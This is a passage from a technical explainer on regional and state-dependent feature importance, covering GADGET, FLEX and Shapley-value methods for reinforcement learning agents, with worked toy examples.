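GADGET tries every possible split, such as "speed above 0" or "humidity above 60%". For each split, it sums $R_j$ over both halves and all the features of interest, and it keeps the split with the lowest total. It then repeats the process within each half. In the wind model, the wind's curves rise for northbound riders and fall for southbound riders. One split at a speed of 0 makes all the wind's curves within each half identical, so GADGET solves the example that R-LOCO fails on.

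REPID, an earlier method, is a special case of GADGET that considers the curves of only one feature. It produces a different set of regions for each feature, which makes the results hard to combine. GADGET can find one set of regions for several features at once.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on 500 simulated cases in which the slope of $x_1$ was 3 if $x_3$ was positive and −3 otherwise. They fitted a small neural network, whose partial dependence curve for $x_1$ was nearly flat. GADGET split at $x_3 = -0.003$, very close to the true boundary of 0, which removed 99% of the differences between curves over all three features.

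The result is a set of effect curves for each region, but an analyst can get a ranking by calculating permutation importance within each region. In the sorter, one split on the mode is enough. Weight then scores 2 during loading, and every other feature scores 0, including the mode, which no longer varies. R-LOCO gives the mode 0.5 because it compares models fitted to all the parcels. A regional ranking should always appear with the rule for its region, or readers may think that the mode doesn't matter.

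Regions can also show where a model uses an unwanted feature. Using data on 3,373 defendants, Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, had rated a defendant's risk of violent reoffending as high or low. GADGET split the defendants first by age and then by number of earlier crimes, and the resulting four regions removed 86% of the differences between curves. Ethnicity and gender made little difference to the predicted risk of older defendants with few earlier crimes and younger defendants with many, but a much larger difference for older defendants with many earlier crimes and younger defendants with few. A global score for ethnicity would average over all four groups. The results describe the researchers' own model, and the researchers point out that they don't support conclusions about COMPAS itself.

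For hourly bicycle rentals in 2011 and 2012, GADGET made a single split, between working days and other days. Rentals peaked during the rush hours on working days and around the middle of the day on other days. This split is much easier to explain to a rental company than a cluster of score vectors. Herbinger and colleagues have another reason to prefer rules. Some methods cluster the curves first and then fit a decision tree to describe the clusters, which earlier work by Herbinger and others found can be misleading. R-LOCO's clusters have the same weakness if the fitted tree describes them poorly.

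The method of Laberge and colleagues from the masking test also looks for regions, but Amoukou and Brunel describe it as seeking those where several explanation methods agree. The sorter example shows why this can help. Over all parcels, some scores tie the mode with weight and others put it third. Among loading parcels, every method ranks weight first and gives the other features no importance. But agreement between rankings doesn't prove that a region is uniform. In the wind model, permutation importance, LOCO, SHAP and SAGE all rank the two features equally over all the riders, even though the wind has opposite effects on two halves of them.

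### Regions with five cases

*FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) compares regional and global rankings directly. It scores each feature by the share of counterfactuals in which the feature's value has changed, where a counterfactual is an altered version of a case for which the model gives a different prediction. The main example is a random forest that predicts the severity of traffic accidents, using a dataset of 12,316 records from Addis Ababa.

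For the global ranking, Keshtmand and colleagues generated ten counterfactuals for each of 200 severe accidents. For each regional ranking, they picked one severe accident that met a condition, such as a driver with more than ten years of experience, and added the four most similar accidents that also met it. Weather ranked sixth of nine features globally but first in a region of accidents in the rain. The correlation between regional and global scores was 0.35 in a region of experienced drivers and 0.50 in a region of drivers with less than a year of experience. The researchers conclude that global explanations may not apply to all parts of the data.

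The conclusion is plausible, but these correlations are weak evidence for it because five accidents is a small sample. The nine global scores are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Scores vary so much between accidents that an average over five random ones would typically be off by about 0.09. If these errors are independent across features, the average scores of five accidents picked at random from the whole dataset would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the global scores. The two regional correlations aren't far below that, so chance could explain much of the apparent difference between regions.

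### Chance regions and unstable boundaries

Larger regions have this problem too, to a lesser degree. If an analyst divides the data into four equal regions and the scores vary as much within each as they did overall, the margins of error double.

The search for regions can also create false differences between them. Suppose colour's real score is 0 everywhere, but errors in the fitted models give its case-level scores a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the clustering separates positive scores from negative ones, colour will average +0.08 in one region and −0.08 in the other. A noise feature would then seem to matter in some contexts. R-LOCO can make this error because it averages the same scores that it clustered. The analyst can check for it by recalculating the scores on cases that were not used to form the regions.

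Noise features can also end up in the rules. In one simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, $x_1$ and $x_2$ interacted, $x_3$ was nearly a copy of $x_2$, and $x_4$ had no effect. GADGET also split on $x_3$, and in some runs on $x_4$. Their remedy, PINT, applies the permuted-target test to the curves and keeps only the features whose curves differ more than they do in 95% of the shuffled runs. After this selection, GADGET split only on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

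Boundaries become less reliable when features are strongly correlated, because the curves extend into combinations of values that rarely occur. Herbinger and colleagues repeated their simulation with the slopes of 3 and −3 at several correlations between $x_1$ and $x_3$, with thirty runs at each. Up to a correlation of 0.7, GADGET always chose the correct feature for its first split. At 0.9, with neural networks, it chose correctly in only 70% of runs using the usual curves, but in every run using accumulated local effects. Accumulated local effects measure how predictions change over short intervals of a feature, using only the cases in each interval, so they largely avoid rare combinations. Even then, another model that predicts equally well may have different regions.

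### How many regions?

Splitting further makes each region more uniform, but if every case has its own region, the analyst is back to local explanations. GADGET stops splitting when it reaches any of three limits set by the analyst: a maximum number of levels, a minimum number of cases per region, or a minimum improvement relative to the previous split.

The number of regions found also depends on the choice of curves. In a simulation with five true regions and a boosted tree model, the median was 5 with partial dependence, 7 with accumulated local effects and 2 with SHAP values calculated once for the whole dataset. SHAP divides the credit for an interaction among all the features involved, so complicated interactions show up only weakly in each feature's scores. Recalculating the SHAP values after every split raised the median to 5, but this takes much more computation.

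The exact number of clusters seems to matter less for R-LOCO. In the model with sums, it found 96% to 98% of the active features with 2, 4, 8 or 20 clusters. In the model with products, it never found more than 64% with these settings, so adding clusters didn't fix the poor clustering. Amoukou and Brunel suggest comparing clusterings by how much the scores vary within clusters. This is useful for comparing methods that use the same number of clusters, but not for choosing that number, because more clusters nearly always reduce the variation.

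More regions also mean more curves to read. For a spam filter with 57 features, Herbinger and colleagues used PINT and another feature-selection method to select 12 features, and GADGET then found five regions. That leaves 12 features to study instead of 57, but each has five curves.

### Rare states

Whether a rare state gets its own region depends on how large its effect is. The faulty sorter adds ±3 for colour when a parcel is fragile. The 2% of parcels that are fragile have local LOCO scores of about 9 for both colour and the fragile flag, while other parcels score close to 0 on both. With two clusters, K-means would separate the fragile parcels from the rest, because this reduces the spread six times as much as separating loading from unloading. The analyst would discover the fault but still see loading and unloading mixed together.

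Now suppose that colour adds only ±1.5. It still decides the belt for every fragile parcel, and half of them still go to the wrong one. But two clusters would separate loading from unloading and split the fragile parcels between the two. Colour would score 0.045 in each region, far below the 1 for weight or size. A third cluster would group the fragile parcels together again, but the analyst would see no sign in the two-cluster result that a third is needed.

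A minimum region size can rule out a rare region altogether. In several of their simulations, Herbinger and colleagues required each region to contain at least 40 of the 1,000 cases, so GADGET could not have isolated a state that occurs in 2% of cases. A lower minimum would allow it, but that region's ranking would then depend on only 20 cases.

R-LOCO can also miss a rare state when it assigns new cases to clusters. Suppose it has found a cluster of 20 fragile parcels, and the data contain 100 further two-valued features unrelated to fragility. Distance is Manhattan, with each of these features coded as −1 or +1 and the fragility flag as 0 or 1. The flag then brings a new fragile parcel closer to the fragile cluster than to the ordinary one by 1, on average, but chance differences in the other features typically change this gap by about 2. Many fragile parcels would therefore get the explanation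 for ordinary ones.

Someone who already suspects a particular state doesn't need to search for regions. If the depot calculates permutation importance for the original faulty sorter using only parcels with the fragile flag, colour comes first with a score of 18, while weight and size score 1 each.

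## How does importance change between the states of a reinforcement learning agent?

The depot can rank the features for its fragile parcels alone because the sorter handles each parcel separately. In reinforcement learning, a model makes a series of decisions, and each one influences which situations it faces next. At every step, the model, called an *agent*, observes the state of its environment, such as the positions of a taxi and its passenger, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. The agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

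An agent's *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from a given step onward,

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight. In the examples with several steps below, we take $\gamma = 1$. The *value function* $v^\pi(s)$ is the return that one would expect from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. The features are the parts of the state, such as the taxi's coordinates.

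### Important for what?

A feature can be important for the action an agent chooses, the return it achieves, or the return someone would predict. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) call these targets behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Their framework, SVERL, calculates a separate set of Shapley values for each.

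They illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that passes two junctions. A sign at each junction shows a direction and a distance, and the car turns the way the sign points. At the first junction, both turns lead to the goal by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn ends the trip. Each turn gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The sign's direction and distance get equal importance scores because each is enough to identify the junction.

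| Score of each feature | Turn chosen | Return achieved | Return predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The sign determines the turn at both junctions, but the car would do equally well without the sign at the first. At the second, turning at random would reduce the expected return from 9 to 4, and the two features share this difference of 5. For predictions, the baseline is 8.5, the average of the predicted returns at the first junction (8) and the second (9). Learning that the car is at the first junction therefore lowers the prediction by 0.5, although the sign does no harm there.

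Several earlier papers ran SHAP on an agent's value function, which explains only predictions. Beechey and colleagues use a game of noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent to show how misleading this can be. An agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so its value function is 0 in every state, and all nine squares get a prediction score of 0. In one state, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent will lose unless it blocks the third square. The outcome scores in that state are highest for the two squares with the opponent's marks.

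The value function can also make a feature seem important when the agent has no use for it. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one behind LUCID, give an example with a single step and the reward

$$R = 100\,s_2 + a\,s_1,$$

where the features $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the action $a$ all lie between −1 and 1. The best action is 1 when $s_1$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The value of $s_2$ can change the reward by up to 200, but it never changes the best action. The paper compares it to crop pests, which reduce the harvest but don't affect how much water the field needs.

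Wang, Meng and colleagues score a feature by changing it by a small amount $\delta$ and dividing the resulting change in either the action or the value by $\delta$. With the best action, the value is $100\,s_2 + |s_1|$. At $s_1 = 0.5$, raising $s_2$ by 0.1 changes the value by 10, for a score of 100, while raising $s_1$ by 0.1 changes it by 0.1, for a score of 1. The value-based score therefore ranks $s_2$ first, although the policy does not depend on it.

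The action-based score of $s_2$ is 0 in every state, which is correct. But the score of $s_1$ is also 0 in most states, because raising $s_1$ by 0.1 changes the action only if $s_1$ crosses from negative to positive. If $s_1$ is evenly spread between −1 and 1, this happens in 5% of states. Wang, Meng and colleagues found the same weakness in blackjack, where the action-based score of the player's hand was 0 at most steps because one point more or less didn't change the decision. They recommend the action-based score by default, with the value-based score as a supplement.

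Hiding a feature completely works better here than changing it slightly. If the agent can't see $s_1$, it has to guess between −1 and 1, and its expected reward drops by $|s_1|$, or 0.5 on average. If it can't see $s_2$, its expected reward stays the same. When the features are independent and uniformly distributed, the Shapley values of $s_2$ for behaviour and outcomes are 0 in every state. For predictions, the average absolute Shapley value is 50 for $s_2$ and 0.25 for $s_1$.

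### Hiding features in one state

To hide features from an agent, one has to decide what it would do without them. SVERL assumes that the agent acts as it does, on average, in all the states that look the same on the features it can still see. If $A$ is the set of visible features, the agent's policy becomes

$$\pi_A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(S,a) \mid S_A = s_A\right],$$

where the average weights each state by how often the agent visits it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduced a local score for performance based on this policy. The payout of a group of features is

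$$v_s(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[G \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow } \pi_A \text{ in } s \text{ and } \pi \text{ elsewhere}\right].$$

The agent sees only the features in $A$ whenever it is in state $s$, and all the features in other states. The Shapley values divide the return gained from seeing all the features in $s$ among those features.

The 2025 paper illustrates the calculation with a small grid world. The agent's features are its coordinates $x$ and $y$. It starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability, moves east from state 1 to state 2, and then moves north through states 3 and 4 to the goal. It loses 1 point per move and gains 10 at the goal. Half of all trips start in state 2, so the agent spends one seventh of its steps in state 1 and two sevenths in each of the other three states.

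If the agent sees neither coordinate in state 1, it goes north with probability 6/7, because that is the right move in the other three states. North is blocked in state 1, so the agent needs seven attempts on average to leave, and its expected return is 0. If it sees only $x$, that is enough to identify state 1, and its expected return is 6. If it sees only $y$, it can't distinguish state 1 from state 2, where it spends twice as much time. It then goes east with probability 1/3 and needs three attempts on average, so its expected return is 4. The Shapley value of $x$ is therefore ½ · (6 + 2) = 4, and that of $y$ is ½ · (4 + 0) = 2.

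The table adds the scores for the chosen action, calculated in the same way from the probability of taking it.

| State | Share of steps | $x$, chosen action | $y$, chosen action | $x$, return | $y$, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 0.24 | −0.10 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2/7 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In state 2, seeing only $y$ makes the agent less likely to act correctly. Without any information, it goes north, the correct action, with probability 6/7. When it sees only $y$, the probability falls to 2/3 because it could also be in state 1.

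When each state is weighted by the share of steps the agent spends in it, the return scores average 0.71 for $x$ and 0.29 for $y$. State 1 contributes four fifths of the average for $x$, although the agent spends only a seventh of its time there. It contributes the entire average for $y$, because the scores in the other three states cancel out. Someone who saw only the averages would think that $y$ helps a little everywhere.

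Scores for actions and for returns can also rank the features differently in a single state. In state 5 of another grid world from the 2023 paper, $x$ contributes more than $y$ to the probability of the best action, north, but the two contribute equally to performance because seeing $x$ also makes the worst action, east, more likely. In state 2 of the same grid, $x$ and $y$ contribute equally to the best action, but $y$ contributes more to performance because seeing $x$ alone makes the worst action there more likely.

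### Hiding features everywhere

To measure importance for the whole task, Beechey and colleagues hide the features in every state, so that the agent follows $\pi_A$ throughout:

$$v_s^{\text{all}}(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[G \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow } \pi_A \text{ everywhere}\right].$$

The Shapley values $\phi_j(v_s^{\text{all}})$ still depend on the starting state $s$. Averaging them over the agent's visits gives one score per feature:

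$$\Phi_j = \sum_s p^\pi(s)\,\phi_j\left(v_s^{\text{all}}\right),$$

where $p^\pi(s)$ is the share of steps that the agent spends in $s$.

The 2023 paper reports global scores of 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$ in the grid world from the table. These figures match a calculation that gives state 1 two sevenths of the steps and state 2 one seventh, apparently swapping the two shares by mistake. With the shares in the table, the scores are 0.86 and 0.36. The feature $x$ ranks first either way, but the swap raises its score by two thirds even though the agent is the same.

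A signed average can't rank features by their effect on behaviour. The 2025 paper proves that a feature's contributions to the probability of any action average to 0 over the agent's visits. In the grid world, $x$ lowers the probability of going north by 0.76 in state 1 and raises it by 0.24, 0.07 and 0.07 in the other states. State 1 counts half as much as each of the others, so the weighted sum is 0. Contributions to predictions also average to 0, so ranking features for either behaviour or predictions requires absolute values, as with SHAP.

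The average of a feature's outcome scores is generally not zero. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues presented this average as the feature's contribution to the agent's performance in its environment, but in 2025 they wrote that it is unclear whether averaging the local scores gives useful insight.

### How importance changes during an episode

Many tasks have stages that need different information. In the Taxi environment, a common test for agents, the agent must pick up a passenger and take them to one of four locations. Beechey and colleagues examined two states under an optimal policy. Before the pick-up, the passenger's location contributed most to the action, and the destination had a small negative score, possibly because an agent that knows only the destination may drive there too early. With the passenger on board, the passenger feature and the destination contributed most, with similar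 scores. A global ranking would put the destination somewhere between its importance in these two states.

This example also shows how easy it is to explain a wrong score. The 2023 paper gave a plausible reason why the taxi's $y$ coordinate mattered more than its $x$ coordinate in these states, but the researchers acknowledge in the 2025 paper that they had accidentally swapped the two.

In their small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. Before the first guess, the empty board determines what the agent does but has an outcome score of 0, because all four opening guesses are equally good. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue has a high outcome score because it leaves only AB and BA. But its prediction score is negative, because a clue of 0 would have left only BB, and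 the expected result would have been better.

Minesweeper is harder to summarise with one ranking. The board had 16 squares and two hidden mines, which gives about 175,000 possible states. In the two successive states shown in the paper, the same square had by far the highest outcome score. The agent opened it in the first state, and only the number under it could show exactly where the second mine was. In another game, a different square would matter most. An average over many games would probably show only which positions tend to be useful, and would not help explain a particular move.

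Wang, Meng and colleagues follow the scores step by step. In a simulated moon landing, they identify three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Features with high or rising importance |
|---|---|---|
| Free fall | 0–70 | Angle, angular velocity, horizontal velocity |
| Adjustment | 70–170 | Vertical velocity |
| Touchdown | From 170 | Horizontal position, horizontal velocity |

This makes physical sense, since the lander first has to correct its drift and tilt, and later has to slow its fall. However, the detailed chart covers only one landing, and the researchers chose the phase boundaries by looking at the chart's peaks.

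Their other example is a car that has to stop at an obstacle as quickly as possible. The best policy accelerates fully up to a critical distance and then brakes fully. The importance of the remaining distance was 0 for almost the whole trip and peaked at 0.5 between steps 303 and 322, when the car switched from accelerating to braking. The width of this peak depends partly on $\delta$, because a larger change in the distance can affect the decision further from the switching point. A score of 0 means only that an error of size $\delta$ would not have changed the agent's action, so the agent may still be using the distance.

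In the same example, the distance from the start scores as high as the remaining distance, although the policy doesn't use it. This is because the method relies on a causal model in which moving the car along the road changes both distances. The score is reasonable if the question is what the car would have done further along the road, but it would mislead a technician into thinking that a faulty reading of the distance from the start could cause a crash.

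### Irrelevant observations

An agent's observations often include things it doesn't need, such as the colour of the floor. Whether such a feature gets a score of 0 depends on how one hides the other features. In an example from the 2025 paper, an agent moves clockwise around a two-by-two grid in which every square has a number and a colour. The number alone identifies the square, so the agent could do without the colour. In the only red square, colour and number each contribute 0.375 to the chosen action. In one of the two green squares, the number contributes 0.625 and the colour 0.125.

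Like SHAP with dependent features, SVERL would give colour this credit even if the policy never used it. Suppose the earlier grid world also had a lamp that was on only in state 1, and the agent ignored it. In the states that the agent visits, the lamp would give exactly the same information as $x$. The return scores in state 1 would therefore change from 4 for $x$ and 2 for $y$ to 2.33 for $x$, 2.33 for the lamp and 1.33 for $y$. The unused lamp would tie with $x$ for first place, both in this state and in the global ranking.

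The alternative is to draw the hidden values from all states, as in ordinary shuffling. An unused feature then always scores 0, but some of the resulting states can't occur, such as state 3 with the lamp on. Beechey and colleagues prefer their version partly because it avoids such states. They add that most trained models use every feature to some degree, so a score of exactly 0 would be rare. The alternative still seems better for checking whether an agent uses an irrelevant input, because a high score under their version may reflect only a correlation.

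A random number that the environment generates independently at every step carries no information about the state. If the policy also ignores it, both versions give it an importance of exactly 0 in every state.

If the policy does use a noise feature, outcome scores may not reveal it. Suppose the faulty sorter, which sends fragile parcels to a belt according to their colour, is an agent that earns 1 for the correct belt and 0 for the wrong one. If we hide only the colour of a fragile parcel, the agent picks either belt with equal probability and earns 0.5 on average. With the colour visible, it earns 1 for half of the fragile parcels and 0 for the others. Seeing the colour adds 0.5 as often as it subtracts 0.5, so its average effect on the outcome is 0 even among fragile parcels. The effect on behaviour doesn't cancel, because seeing the colour raises the probability of the chosen belt from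 0.5 to 1 for every fragile parcel. An analyst looking for noise features should therefore examine the behaviour scores separately for different kinds of state.

### Grouping states in a policy graph

Nobody can read the scores of 175,000 states one by one. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarises a policy as a graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats similarly, and the arrows show how likely the agent is to move from one group to another. As with the regional rankings in the previous section, each group has its own important features.

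Their algorithm, APG Gen, works with features that are either 0 or 1. It first groups the states by the action that the agent takes in them. Within each group, it then scores every feature $j$ by how much the value function differs between states with and without it:

$$I_j = (q_0 - q_1)\sqrt{p_0\,p_1},$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of the states in which the feature is 0 and 1, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of those states in the group. The algorithm finds the highest absolute score in any group, splits that group by that feature, and repeats this until all the scores are below a threshold. The features used to form a group are the ones that it reports as important there.

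Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm on a simulated workshop in which the agent has to make a certain item, and many items require others as ingredients. Each feature records whether the agent has a particular item. In one example, a group contains all the states in which the agent has items 2 and 3, and the agent always makes item 1 in those states. The other features don't matter in this group, although they may in others.

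With 15 items, there are 32,768 combinations. Given transitions from 10% of the non-terminal states, the algorithm correctly classified features as important or unimportant in over 93% of cases, and with 80% of the states it reached 98.7%. A baseline would make these figures easier to judge. For example, if two of the 15 features were important in a typical state, calling every feature unimportant would be right 87% of the time. The graphs stayed small, growing more slowly than the number of items, while the number of states grew exponentially to about a billion.

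The workshop suits the method because every step has a penalty of 1, so a state's value depends directly on how many steps remain. In other tasks, the value function may be a poor guide to behaviour. An example is the earlier reward $100\,s_2 + a\,s_1$, with both features and the action equal to either −1 or 1. Grouping by action separates the states by $s_1$, which is then constant within each group and scores 0. The feature $s_2$ has an absolute score of 100, so the algorithm splits both groups by it and would report it as the important feature everywhere, leaving out $s_1$, the only feature the policy uses.

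The original parcel sorter would cause a different problem. If it earns 1 for every correct parcel and never makes a mistake, its value is 1 in all states, so the algorithm would stop after forming one group for each belt and never separate loading from unloading. Topin and Veloso note that a different measure can replace the value function, and an analyst would need one for tasks like these.

### Rare states

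Global averages of feature importance for an agent weight each state by how often the agent visits it. Beechey and colleagues mention a self-driving car that has to brake for a person or pull over for an ambulance. Detecting the person or the ambulance matters a great deal in a few states, while detecting road markings matters in many. The average is useful for their purpose of deciding which parts of a road system to improve, but less useful for deciding which sensor must never fail.

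A made-up cart in the parcel depot shows how much can disappear. At each step, a line on the floor tells it to turn left or right, and a wrong action costs 1. But at one step in 1,000, a sensor reports a person ahead, and the cart has to brake. Failing to brake costs 100. To keep the calculation short, each step counts as a separate episode, and the two features are independent. Applying SVERL's formulas gives these scores:

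| | Floor line | Person sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action, ordinary step | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Chosen action, person ahead | 0 | 1.00 |
| Chosen action, average over steps | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Return, ordinary step | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Return, person ahead | 0 | 99.9 |
| Return, average over steps | 0.50 | 0.10 |

When a person is ahead, the sensor alone determines what the cart does. Averaged over all steps, however, it contributes almost 300 times less to the chosen action than the floor line does. Its average contribution to the return, which includes the collision penalty, is still only a fifth of the line's. The two would be equal if the penalty were about 500, so the ranking depends partly on the penalty that the reward's designer chose.

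Visit shares also depend on how well the agent behaves. In the grid world above, the agent never enters a fifth state, so that state has a weight of 0 in every average. States near the edge of a loading platform would also have a weight of 0 if the cart always used a sensor to keep well away from the edge. The better the cart avoids the edge, the less the average shows about what it would do there. If someone later narrowed the aisle so that the cart had to pass close to the edge, the old ranking would not show which sensors matter there.

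A policy graph groups states by action before computing importance, so it would keep the cart's emergency stops in a separate group, provided that the sample contains any. But if the cart also brakes at the end of every aisle, the emergency stops share a group with thousands of routine ones, and the factor $\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$ reduces the person sensor's score. If one braking step in 1,000 is an emergency, the factor is 0.03, compared with 0.5 for a feature that is present half the time.
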